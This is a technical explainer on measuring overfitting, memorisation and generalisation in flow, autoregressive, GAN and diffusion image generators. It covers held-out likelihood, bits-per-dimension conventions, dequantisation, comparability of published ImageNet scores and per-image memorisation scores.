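# Judging overfitting and generalisation in likelihood-based and adversarial image generators

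## The two kinds of image generator and what overfitting means for them

An image generator is a neural network that produces new images resembling those in a dataset. Researchers treat the dataset as a sample from an unknown probability distribution over all possible images, and they want the network to approximate that distribution and produce further samples from it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and fifty thousand such images leave almost all of the space of possible images empty. A generator therefore has to go beyond its examples, and doing so correctly is called generalisation. Overfitting is, loosely, the failure to generalise because the network has fitted the particular examples too closely.

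To check for overfitting, researchers split their data into three sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose between designs and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final score. This is straightforward for a classifier because each held-out image has a correct label, but a generator has no correct answer to compare with. The closest substitute is the probability the model assigns to real images it wasn't trained on. If that probability is high, the model has learned something more general than its training set. Flows and autoregressive models can compute this probability, but generative adversarial networks (GANs) can't, which causes most of the difficulty in judging them.

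### How each family works

Most generators turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. An encoder does the reverse and finds the code for a given image. A model's support is the set of images to which it gives non-zero probability. The model will never produce an image outside its support.

A flow is an invertible network that maps each image to a code with as many numbers as the image has. Training adjusts the weights so that these codes look like draws from a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian, with a correction for how much the network stretches or compresses space. Running the network backwards turns fresh Gaussian noise into new images. Because each image corresponds to exactly one code, both the code and the model's density at that image can be computed exactly. The density is above zero for every possible image. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) showed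 that a flow trained purely for likelihood could produce large, realistic-looking images, taking about 130 milliseconds for a 256-by-256 image on one consumer graphics card. However, invertibility restricts which layers a designer may use, and *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) lists it among the reasons why flows can become computationally demanding at high resolution.

An autoregressive model predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, usually pixel by pixel from the top left corner. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the actual next value. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole image. Because the network rarely assigns any pixel value zero probability, the model's support normally includes every possible image. Sampling is slow because the model has to draw each pixel and feed it back in before drawing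 the next. According to Kingma and Dhariwal, this typically takes several orders of magnitude longer than sampling from a flow. They also count variational autoencoders as likelihood-based, but those optimise only a lower bound on the log-probability.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a different arrangement, with two networks. The generator turns a random code into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training pushes the discriminator towards better estimates and the generator towards images that raise the discriminator's error rate. If both networks could represent any function, this game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs a probability of one half for every image.

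GAN training produces a sampler that doesn't compute the probability of an image, so Chen (2025), in *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*, classes GANs as implicit models. A generator that starts from a code of, say, a hundred numbers can only produce images on a thin surface inside a space of 3,072 dimensions. This surface has no volume, so the generator has no density in the ordinary sense, and a real photograph will almost certainly lie off the surface. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) treats the likelihood in such cases as ill-defined and substitutes a different probabilistic model before estimating anything.

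### Three meanings of overfitting

People who say a generator overfits may mean different things. The textbook sense is overfitting the training objective, where the model's score on training images keeps improving while its score on held-out images stalls or gets worse. The difference between the two scores, called the train–test gap, measures this overfitting. For a likelihood-based model, the score is the log-probability, which can be computed on both sets. A GAN's generator has no comparable score, because its loss depends on a discriminator that changes throughout training and doesn't involve held-out images.

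Copying is a property of the samples and means that some of them nearly duplicate particular training images. The experiments in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) count a sample as memorised when its distance to the nearest training image is at most a third of its distance to the second nearest, or one ninth in squared distance. This test needs no absolute distance threshold, but it would miss a copy of any picture that appears twice in the training set, since the two nearest images would be equally close.

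In its loosest usage, "overfitting" covers any generator whose distribution fails to match the true one. This includes washed-out samples, wrong proportions, and mode dropping, where the generator never produces whole kinds of image found in the data. Many of these faults have nothing to do with fitting the examples too closely, so "poor generalisation" would be a better name. A match with the true distribution is also the hardest thing to verify. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, suppose that a typical image distribution contains about $10^{50}$ distinct images. With that many, no test based on samples alone could establish that a model covers them all.

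A generator can avoid copying its training images and still fail to match the distribution they came from. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of faces might produce only new faces but never one with glasses. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove that something similar can happen in diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Training can pass through a long period in which the training loss is almost zero but the samples match neither the training set nor the true distribution. Their proof covers an idealised kernel model, which is very different from the networks people use. But Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, report a compatible result for full-size image models, where the gap between validation and training error widened as training went on,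 whether or not any given sample was a verbatim copy.

The meanings are also not independent. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that diffusion models cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the number of training images grows exponentially with their dimension. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) counts a generator as generalising only when its samples have both fidelity and novelty. Pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while copies of training images have fidelity but lack novelty.

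### The memorising baseline

Without constraints on the model, both training objectives lead it to copy the training set. Suppose a dataset has $N$ distinct images and the model can represent any distribution. The average log-probability on the training set is then highest when the model gives each training image probability $1/N$ and everything else zero. For 50,000 images, that comes to less than 16 bits per image, which is just enough to identify one entry in a list of that length. The GAN objective has the same optimum, since the only real images the discriminator receives are the training set. Buchanan and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful diffusion model, perfectly optimised, also always reproduces its training data. Practical networks generalise because something about their architecture or training keeps them from reaching the optimum.

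A memorising baseline, which stores the training images and replays them at random, produces flawless samples because each one is a real photograph, but it does not generalise at all. Held-out log-likelihood reveals this failure because the baseline assigns probability zero to any image it has not stored, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone looking at the samples would not notice the failure unless they knew the training set.

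The usual automatic scores don't either. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the baseline with a GAN on three of them. The Inception Score uses a pretrained classifier and rises when the classifier labels individual samples confidently and the labels vary across samples. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of real and generated images in a classifier's feature space. The third score comes from an independent critic, a network trained solely for evaluation to distinguish generated images from real ones.

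| Score from Gulrajani and colleagues | Better | GAN | Memorising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | higher | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | lower | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | lower | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Independent critic, training images | lower | 12.8 | 0.000169 |
| Independent critic, test images | lower | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Switching to test images is the standard remedy for overfitting, but the third row shows that it barely helps here. The baseline's FID worsens from 0.51 to 5.63 but remains far better than the GAN's, because the training set is itself a fair sample from the true distribution, so its mean and covariance are close to those of the test set. The GAN comes out ahead only when the critic is applied to test images, and then by a modest margin.

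Gulrajani and colleagues turn the comparison into a minimum requirement. Write $p$ for the true distribution, $q$ for the model's distribution, $\hat{p}_{\text{train}}$ for the memorising baseline, and $D$ for whichever measure of discrepancy one has chosen. The model outperforms memorisation under $D$ if

$$D(p, q) < D(p, \hat{p}_{\text{train}}).$$

The result depends on $D$ as much as on the model. A GAN that scores worse than the store under FID may still produce far more varied images than the store contains, but that variety does little to improve its FID. This matters most when people build models to win on a score. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), which draws lessons from a large generative-modelling competition, lists this weakness as a drawback of both the Inception Score and FID.

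*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that average log-likelihood and the visual fidelity of samples are largely independent when the data has many dimensions, so good-looking samples are weak evidence of a good likelihood.

### Glow's four complaints about GANs

In their related-work section, Kingma and Dhariwal grant that GANs are best known for synthesising large and realistic images, but list four downsides: GANs generally have no encoder, they generally lack full support over the data, they are difficult to optimise, and it is difficult to assess whether they overfit or generalise.

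The list is a good starting point, but its claims come from researchers presenting a rival method, and the paper contains no experiment on any of them. Only the claim about support has a citation. The claims also differ in kind. The standard design has no encoder, but someone could add one or find the code of a given image by other means. The difficulty of optimisation describes what practitioners had experienced by 2018, and better methods could reduce it. Whether a GAN leaves out part of the data has to be checked for each GAN. The complaint about assessment partly follows from the others, because without a density or an encoder one cannot test the model directly on a held-out image and can only examine its samples.

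The list also doesn't divide GANs cleanly from likelihood-based models. Autoregressive models have no compact latent code either. Chen describes them as lacking explicit latent variables, and Kingma and Dhariwal themselves point out that the hidden layers of such a model have unknown marginal distributions, which makes it hard to edit an image by changing them. Someone who wants to blend two photographs by averaging their codes is therefore not much better off with an autoregressive model than with a GAN. Flows offer an exact code for every image, although it is as large as the image. The complaint about encoders is therefore an argument for flows, but a weak one for likelihood-based models as a class.

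### Where the families stand in 2026

Diffusion models and their close relatives now lead image generation, but they give only limited access to explicit densities, as Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Normalizing Flow Maps*. Flows have meanwhile made a comeback, which *FARMER* (2025) traces through TARFlow, STARFlow and JetFormer. TARFlow is both a flow and an autoregressive model. It stacks autoregressive layers built from causal transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and *STARFlow* (2025) likens each layer to next-token prediction. *STARFlow-V* (2025), which extends the approach to video, rates STARFlow's text-to-image quality as competitive with state-of-the-art diffusion models. However, Ruscio and colleagues point out that the leading flows need noise added to their training images to train stably. These flows therefore give exact probabilities for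 noised images, but not for the clean images produced by a final denoising step.

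## How to compute and read held-out likelihood

A flow or autoregressive model can compute the log-likelihood of each held-out image in a single pass through the network, without generating samples. The score depends on conventions about noise, scaling and preprocessing, so two published scores are comparable only when these match.

### The density of a flow

Write $f$ for the flow, $x$ for an image with $D$ pixel values, $z = f(x)$ for its code, and $p_Z$ for the density of the Gaussian noise that the codes should resemble. The density at $x$ follows because $f$ moves probability around without creating or destroying any. A tiny region around $x$ holds exactly as much probability as the region around $z$ onto which $f$ maps it. If $f$ doubles the region's volume, the same probability fills twice the space around $z$, so the density at $x$ must be twice the density at $z$. In general,

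$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

This is the change-of-variables formula. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each code value with respect to each pixel value, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches volume at $x$. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* that, during training, the first term encourages codes close to zero, where the Gaussian is densest, while the second stops the network from collapsing all images onto that point.

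The determinant is the expensive part. For a general matrix the cost grows with the cube of $D$, which for a 32-by-32 colour image means roughly 29 billion operations per image and layer. Coupling layers avoid this by leaving half of the image alone. The layer splits $x$ into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$, and a neural network reads $x_a$ and outputs a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for every value in $x_b$:

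$$z_a = x_a, \qquad z_b = \frac{x_b - t(x_a)}{s(x_a)}.$$

Since $z_a$ doesn't depend on $x_b$, one block of the Jacobian contains only zeros and the matrix is triangular. Its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are ones for the first half and $1/s$ for the second. With positive scales, the log-determinant is therefore minus the sum of the logarithms of $s$. The network's derivatives may be very complicated, but they are all off the diagonal, so they don't affect the determinant. Inverting the layer with $x_b = s(x_a)\,z_b + t(x_a)$ requires only another forward run of the same network.

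Two pixels are enough for a worked example. Take $x = (0.5, 0.6)$ and suppose that the network, given $x_1 = 0.5$, outputs a shift of 0.2 and a scale of 2. Then $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = (0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.2$. The Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ * & 1/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the star stands for a derivative that nobody needs to work out. Its determinant is one half. With standard normal noise,

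$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{-1.044}_{z_1 = 0.5} \; \underbrace{-\,0.939}_{z_2 = 0.2} \; \underbrace{-\,0.693}_{\log(1/2)} = -2.676 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. Dividing 2.676 by the two pixels and by $\ln 2$ gives 1.93 bits per dimension.

One coupling layer changes only half of the values, so a flow stacks many layers and adds up their log-determinants. It rearranges the values between layers so that each value can eventually influence every other. Kingma and Dhariwal rearrange them with a small learned matrix that mixes the channels at each position. Its determinant takes little compute because the matrix is only as wide as the number of channels. In *Jet*, Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) dropped this matrix and several other components, and got slightly better likelihoods by varying how each layer splits the image.

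### The autoregressive chain rule

An autoregressive model needs no determinant. Any joint probability factorises exactly into conditional ones, so

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

In the common design, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 levels a pixel value can take. If it assigns probability 1/4 to the actual first value and 1/8 to the actual second value, the pair's negative log-likelihood is 2 + 3 = 5 bits, or 2.5 bits per dimension. All the pixel values are available at scoring time, so a network with suitable masking can compute every conditional probability in parallel.

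The two-pixel flow above is also an autoregressive model. It treats $x_1$ as standard normal, and $x_2$ given $x_1$ as normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 2. The two log-densities are −1.044 and −1.632, which again sum to −2.676. TARFlow and STARFlow use this equivalence on a large scale, shifting and scaling each image patch by amounts computed from earlier patches.

A single layer of this kind makes every conditional distribution a Gaussian, which is too rigid for images. *STARFlow* proves that three or more such layers, reading the sequence in alternating directions, can approximate any continuous density. Consistent with this, Zhai and colleagues found that one layer failed to fit the data at all, while two gave much more reasonable results.

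### Why integer pixels need noise

Image files store pixel values as integers from 0 to 255, but a flow defines a density over continuous values, and a density, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. For example, a model of a single pixel could spread its probability equally over 256 strips of width $w$, one starting at each integer. The density inside a strip is $1/(256w)$, so every integer has a negative log-likelihood of $8 + \log_2 w$ bits. This is zero bits with $w = 1/256$ and −2 bits with $w = 1/1024$, and narrower strips lower it without limit. The model has learned only that pixels are integers, not which values are common. The same thing happens on held-out images because their pixels are integers too. Theis and colleagues therefore warn that a density model can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods even on test data.

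The standard remedy, dequantisation, adds noise $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to every pixel value in both training and evaluation. A noisy value can then land anywhere in the unit-wide cell above its integer. The strip model now fails badly, because a fraction $1 - w$ of noisy values fall between the strips, where the density is zero and the log-density is minus infinity.

Theis and colleagues also show what the resulting score means. Write $q$ for the flow's density and $Q(x) = \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du$ for the total probability that the flow gives to the cell belonging to image $x$. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, gives

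$$\int_{[0,1]^D} \log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \log Q(x).$$

An evaluation run estimates the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the log-probability of the stored integer image, so it can't exceed zero. In base 2, $-\log_2 Q(x)$ is the number of bits an ideal lossless compressor built on $Q$ would need for that image. A flow's dequantised score, in bits, is therefore an upper bound on the compressed file size, and spikes in the density can't push the average score below the true entropy of the images.

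A flow gives the exact density of a noisy image, but only a bound on the probability of the image as stored. The bound is tight when the density is flat across each cell. An autoregressive model with 256 output levels gives that probability exactly, so comparisons between the two families are slightly biased against flows. Flow++, a 2019 flow, narrowed the gap by learning a noise distribution $r(u \mid x)$ that depends on the image. The bound then becomes the average of $\log q(x+u) - \log r(u \mid x)$, and uniform noise is the special case $r = 1$. Part of any improvement from this method comes from a tighter bound, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better flow.

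Low numerical precision can make the computed likelihood wrong. Kolesnikov and colleagues point out that modern accelerators often multiply matrices in half precision by default, which removes most of the randomness from the uniform noise added to the pixels and makes the likelihood look too good. They switched to full precision for the steps that split and merge the image. Numerical error can also stop a flow from being invertible, and then the change-of-variables formula no longer describes the network in use. Ruscio and colleagues needed 64-bit arithmetic to keep one of their models invertible. A simple check is to encode and decode some held-out images and measure the reconstruction error.

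### Converting to bits per dimension

With pixel values on their original scale of 0 to 256 after adding noise, the conversion is

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log q(x+u)}{D \ln 2}.$$

Most code rescales the pixels first, which changes the density. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) give the correction in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*. If the program divides pixel values by 256, the change-of-variables formula requires adding $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits per dimension. For pixels rescaled to between −1 and 1, the correction is 7 bits. If the two-pixel example had used intensities divided by 256, its comparable score would be 9.93 instead of 1.93. This score is very poor because a standard normal distribution puts most of its probability outside the range from 0 to 1.

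A model that assigns equal probability to all images scores 8 bits per dimension. Danihelka et al. and Kolesnikov et al. both give this as a reference value. An untrained flow can score above 8, but a trained flow that scores above 8 or implausibly close to zero probably has a bug in its scaling or noise.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. At 8 bits per dimension an image takes 3,072 bytes, its uncompressed size, and at 3 bits per dimension it takes 1,152. An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension amounts to 30.7 bits, or about 21 nats, per image, which makes a typical test image nearly two billion times more probable. For 64-by-64 images, the same improvement amounts to about 85 nats. Differences in the second decimal place can therefore be real differences between density models, though they may not be visible in the samples.

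### Measuring the train–test gap

The first decision is which images to hold out for validation and for testing. The official test set for the public version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, isn't public. *Transformer-VQ* (2023), which presents an autoregressive model, therefore reports final scores on the official validation set and reserves about 80,000 of the training images for validation during development. Near-duplicates also matter, because a model can score well on the test set by memorising if one copy of a photograph is in the training set and another is in the test set.

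Preprocessing, including cropping, resizing, bit depth, pixel scaling and noise, should be fixed before training and identical for all sets. Otherwise the likelihood gap between them will partly reflect differences in preprocessing.

The training loss that a program prints can be worse than the test loss even when the model overfits, because the two are measured under different conditions. The printed loss is usually an average over recent batches, computed with slightly older weights and often with random augmentation and dropout switched on. The test loss comes from one fixed set of weights with augmentation and dropout turned off. A better method is to save the weights at regular intervals and score each saved version on the validation images and on a random sample of training images, under the same conditions. Danihelka and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their flows because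 it makes a network behave differently in training and testing.

Subtracting the training score from the held-out score gives the gap in bits per dimension. The gap widens once the held-out curve flattens while the training curve keeps falling, and a rising held-out curve is the usual signal for early stopping. Danihelka and colleagues trained three flows of different depths by maximum likelihood on 32-by-32 celebrity faces, and for all three the validation loss was only slightly above the training loss. Large modern flows can overfit much more, and the biggest ones that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained overfitted even on 1.2 million images.

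A model can have a small gap and still be poor. The uniform model has a gap of exactly zero but a score of 8. A report needs both the gap, which measures how much of the training score fails to carry over to held-out data, and the held-out score, which measures how good the model is.

The held-out score and the train–test gap are both estimated from a finite number of images, so each should come with an error bar. The standard error of the held-out score is the standard deviation of the per-image scores divided by the square root of the number of images. Per-image scores vary because some content, such as smooth sky, takes far fewer bits to encode than foliage. If their standard deviation on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is 0.6 bits per dimension, the standard error is 0.006. The standard error of the gap also includes the uncertainty of the training score. With 50,000 training images and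 the same spread, it is about 0.0066, so a measured gap of 0.01 would be weak evidence of overfitting.

Comparing two models on the same test images is much more precise. An image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the comparison should use the difference between their scores on each image. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 across 10,000 images, the standard error of their mean is 0.0005, and a lead of 0.01 is well beyond chance. Unfortunately, papers rarely report this standard error, although it is easy to compute from the per-image scores.

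Error bars can also indicate how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. Kingma and Dhariwal show the spread over three training runs with different random seeds. A smaller test sample increases the standard error. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 10,000 randomly chosen images for ImageNet. Using a fifth of a 50,000-image set makes the standard error about 2.2 times larger. Plotting the per-image scores is also useful for checking whether a single outlier has distorted the average, as Danihelka and colleagues did with 19,867 validation images.

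### Published scores and what makes them incomparable

ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels is the usual benchmark for likelihood. In the scores below, Jet's comes from Kolesnikov and colleagues, and Transformer-VQ's comes from the paper of the same name. The rest come from a comparison by Zhai and colleagues, which includes their own model, TARFlow.

| Model | Kind | Year | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
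| PixelCNN | autoregressive | 2016 | 3.83 |
| Glow | flow | 2018 | 3.81 |
| Flow++ | flow | 2019 | 3.69 |
| Sparse Transformer | autoregressive | 2019 | 3.44 |
| Transformer-VQ (1.2 billion parameters) | autoregressive | 2023 | 3.16 |
| Jet | flow | 2024 | 3.66 |
| TARFlow | flow | 2024 | 2.99 |

The broad trend in scores is believable. They have improved by more than 0.8 bits per dimension since 2016, and flows have caught up with autoregressive models after trailing them for years. The ranking of models with similar scores is much less reliable, because "ImageNet at 64 by 64" refers to two different datasets.

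*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the first version of downsampled ImageNet. It warned that the method of shrinking images affects how well they compress, because a blurrier reduction makes neighbouring pixels more alike and easier to predict, and it released its reduced images for that reason. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) supplied a second version, made with a different procedure and intended for training classifiers. Some researchers moved to the second version when the first disappeared from official channels. *Transformer-VQ* uses the second version and states that its results can't be compared directly with scores on the first, but its table doesn't mark which version each model used.

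Zhai and colleagues cite the first version for their benchmark, but their table includes a score of 3.31 for Flow Matching, a relative of diffusion models. *Transformer-VQ* names Flow Matching as the precedent for using the second version, so the comparison seems to mix the two. TARFlow's lead of 0.17 over Transformer-VQ may be real, but confirming it would require running both models on the same files.

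Resolution and bit depth have even larger effects. Jet scores 3.66 at 64 by 64 pixels but 3.93 at 32 by 32, because neighbouring pixels are closer together in the scene at the higher resolution and predict each other better. Some papers keep only 5 bits per colour value, which lowers the uniform score from 8 to 5. Glow's score on 64-by-64 ImageNet falls from 3.81 with 8 bits to 1.76 with 5. In *Generating High Fidelity Images with Subscale Pixel Networks and Multidimensional Upscaling* (2018), an autoregressive model scores about 3.5 with 8 bits and 1.41 with 5. A reader who overlooks the bit depth might mistake either drop for a major improvement in the model.

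Models can also differ in their training data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a collection more than ten times larger, improves Jet's score from 3.66 to 3.58. Kolesnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the model look better than it is, since the two collections are so similar, so they also tested the pretrained model on CIFAR-10, where it scored 3.02 against 3.08 for Flow++. That result is good evidence that more data helps, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison of the two architectures.

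Augmentation is a milder form of the same problem. If a model trained on mirrored copies gives half of an image's probability to the mirror image, it loses only one bit for the whole image, or about 0.0003 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. It can gain far more from reduced overfitting. *Transformer-VQ* avoids both problems by comparing only models trained without extra data or augmentation. It also requires fixed weights during evaluation, which excludes models that keep learning from the test images as they score them.

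### Noised images and latents: TARFlow, iTARFlow and STARFlow

TARFlow's score of 2.99 comes from a different model than the ones that generate its images. Zhai and colleagues trained the likelihood model with ordinary dequantisation noise. When they tried to sample from a model trained this way, they ran into constant numerical problems and got no sensible images. They therefore trained separate models for sampling, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which is more than twenty times the standard deviation of dequantisation noise.

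It would be tempting to compute bits per dimension for the sampling models too, but the result would mean something else. The average score on noisy images can't be lower than the entropy of the noise itself, because no model can predict random noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured in pixel levels, this floor is

$$\log_2\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) \text{ bits per dimension}.$$

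A standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to 6.4 levels, which puts the floor at about 4.7 bits per dimension. Even a perfect model of these noisy images would score worse than Glow does with ordinary dequantisation. Uniform noise one level wide has zero entropy, so it adds no such floor, which is one reason it is the standard. Gaussian noise also overlaps between neighbouring pixel levels, so subtracting its entropy wouldn't turn the score into a probability for the original image.

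In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) train a TARFlow over a range of noise levels. Their model, iTARFlow, receives the noise level $t$ as an extra input and learns the density of the noised images at each level. In pixel space, the levels run from 0.01 to 0.3 for 64-by-64 images and from 0.01 to 0.7 for 256-by-256 images. To generate an image, iTARFlow first produces a very noisy one and then removes the noise in a few steps, following the gradient of its own log-density. The lower limit is 0.01 because training becomes unstable with less noise. This happens because the likelihood near the data has no upper bound, the same degeneracy as in the strip model.

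iTARFlow's training objective is a likelihood throughout, but it has no single likelihood to report. With pixels scaled as in TARFlow, the noise floor rises from about 2.4 bits per dimension at the lowest level to 7.3 at $t = 0.3$, and the training loss is a weighted average over all levels. Chen and colleagues compare their model with others by FID, where it reaches 1.68 on 64-by-64 ImageNet against 2.66 for TARFlow.

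STARFlow models the density of latent values instead of pixels. A pretrained autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and approximately restore it, reduces a 256-by-256 image to a 32-by-32 grid with four channels. STARFlow adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 to these latents and models the density of the result. That density is exact, but its value depends on the arbitrary scale of the latents. Doubling all the noised latents would worsen the score by one bit per dimension without changing the images. The number of dimensions is also debatable, since the image has 196,608 values and the grid has only 4,096.

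A bound on the probability of the image itself does exist. For an image $x$ with noised latents $\tilde{x}$,

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\text{flow}}(\tilde{x}) + \log p_{\text{dec}}(x \mid \tilde{x}) - \log q_{\text{enc}}(\tilde{x} \mid x)\right],$$

where the average runs over the added noise. The flow supplies the first term and the noise distribution the last. The middle term requires a decoder that assigns proper probabilities to pixels. STARFlow's decoder doesn't, because its training combines squared error with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss, and the combination isn't a log-probability. *STARFlow* accordingly uses FID to compare its model with others, and plots negative log-likelihood only to compare versions of different depths. That is a sound use of the number, since those versions share the encoder and the noise.

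Models that predict discrete tokens have a simpler form of the same problem. Suppose a tokeniser represents a 256-by-256 image as 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Even a model that assigns every token equal probability needs only 2,560 bits per image, against about 1.6 million for the raw pixels. Almost all of this reduction comes from detail that the tokeniser discards. Encoding the original image exactly would require a second message containing that detail.

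Few of the newest flows now focus on raw-pixel likelihood. *SRC-Flow* (2026) ranks seven earlier flow results on 256-by-256 ImageNet, from both pixel and latent models, by FID alone. Autoregressive work on raw pixels continues, and *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) finds that next-pixel prediction improves predictably with scale at resolutions up to 64 by 64.

Likelihood scores computed on noised images or latents can't be compared between models, but they can still be used to check a single model for overfitting. For iTARFlow, one can fix a noise level, add fresh noise to both training and held-out images, and subtract one set's average score from the other's. The noise floor is the same for both sets, so it cancels. The lowest noise levels are the most informative because heavy noise hides the fine detail that a network could use to recognise a training image. The same subtraction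 works on STARFlow's latents, provided the held-out images were also absent from the autoencoder's training data.

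## When held-out likelihood gives the wrong impression

A model can have an excellent held-out score and still produce almost nothing but noise. Theis and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd generator, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be a good density model and $q$ a bad one, such as white noise. The generator draws from $p$ one time in a hundred and from $q$ the rest of the time, so its density at any image $x$ is

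$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x) \;\ge\; 0.01\,p(x).$$

The mixture's log-likelihood is at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, below that of $p$. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, while real models can differ by thousands of nats per image. If only one sample in a million came from $p$, the gap would still be at most 13.8 nats, or 0.0065 bits per dimension. This limit depends only on how rarely the mixture samples from $p$, whereas the log-likelihood of an image grows with its number of pixels.

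This defect matters only for sampling. Suppose $p$ scores 3 bits per dimension on a photograph and $q$ is uniform noise, which scores 8. The photograph is then about 10,600 nats more probable under $p$, which easily outweighs the 99-to-1 odds in favour of $q$. The mixture therefore behaves almost exactly like $p$ when used to classify the photograph or fill in missing pixels.

Generating categories in the wrong proportions also has little effect on held-out likelihood. If a category makes up a tenth of the data and a flow generates it a hundred times too rarely, the average log-likelihood falls by less than half a nat per image. The drop is severe when the model gives a kind of image no probability at all.

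A model can also produce great samples but have a terrible likelihood. Theis and colleagues show this by modifying the memorising baseline, adding imperceptible Gaussian noise to the stored training images or to slightly altered versions of them. A new photograph then has a density above zero, but it lies far out in the tail of every Gaussian. If the noise has a standard deviation of one pixel level and the nearest stored image differs from the new one by about 30 levels per value, the score is about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for uniform noise.

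### Copying that the average hides

Theis and colleagues point out that the bad component could reproduce training images instead of producing noise. The samples would then look real 99% of the time, and the held-out log-likelihood would still fall by at most 4.61 nats. A hypothetical calculation extends their argument to the training score. It starts from a base model that scores 3.0 bits per dimension on both training and held-out CIFAR-10 images. The altered generator uses the base model for 1% of its samples and outputs exact copies of training images for the other 99%.

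| Source of the copies | Held-out score | Average training score | Train–test gap | Score of each copied image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 | none copied |
| All 50,000 training images | 3.002 | 0.005 | 2.997 | 0.005 |
| Only 100 training images | 3.002 | 2.996 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

When the copies come from the whole training set, encoding each training image takes under 16 bits, as it does under the memorising baseline. The held-out score is almost unchanged, but the gap of 3 bits per dimension between the training and held-out scores is obvious.

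With only 100 copied images, the average score barely changes, even though 99% of the generator's output is copies of those images. These images score almost zero but make up just 0.2% of the training set, so they lower its average by 0.006. That is about the standard error one would expect with 10,000 test images, and much smaller than the gap between training and test scores for an ordinary flow. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a flow trained on CIFAR-10 that scored 3.386 on its training images and 3.464 on test images, a gap of 0.078.

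The copying is obvious from the scores of individual images, since 100 of them are near zero and the rest are near 3. Scoring every training image and looking at the extremes is worthwhile because a random sample of 1,000 would include only about two of the copied images.

Some images are easy to predict, so an unusually good score doesn't prove that the model copied its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their flow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images 0.589 bits per dimension, the best score of any input they tried. Telling easy images from memorised ones requires knowing how each would have scored if the model had never trained on it.

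### Measuring memorisation one image at a time

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, make that comparison directly. For a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and an image $x_i$ in it, their memorisation score is

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D} \text{ without } x_i),$$

where $P$ is the probability averaged over repeated training runs. A score of zero means that training on the image made no difference to its own probability. A score of 10 nats means that it made the image about 22,000 times more probable. Averaged over all training images, this is roughly the ordinary train–test gap, so the score breaks the gap down into the contributions of individual images.

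Retraining once for every image would take far too much computation. Van den Burg and Williams instead divide the training set into ten parts at random and train ten models, each without one of the parts. They do this for ten different divisions, which gives 100 models. Any given image was in the training data for 90 of them and left out for the other 10. The score is the logarithm of the image's average probability under the 90 minus the same quantity for the 10.

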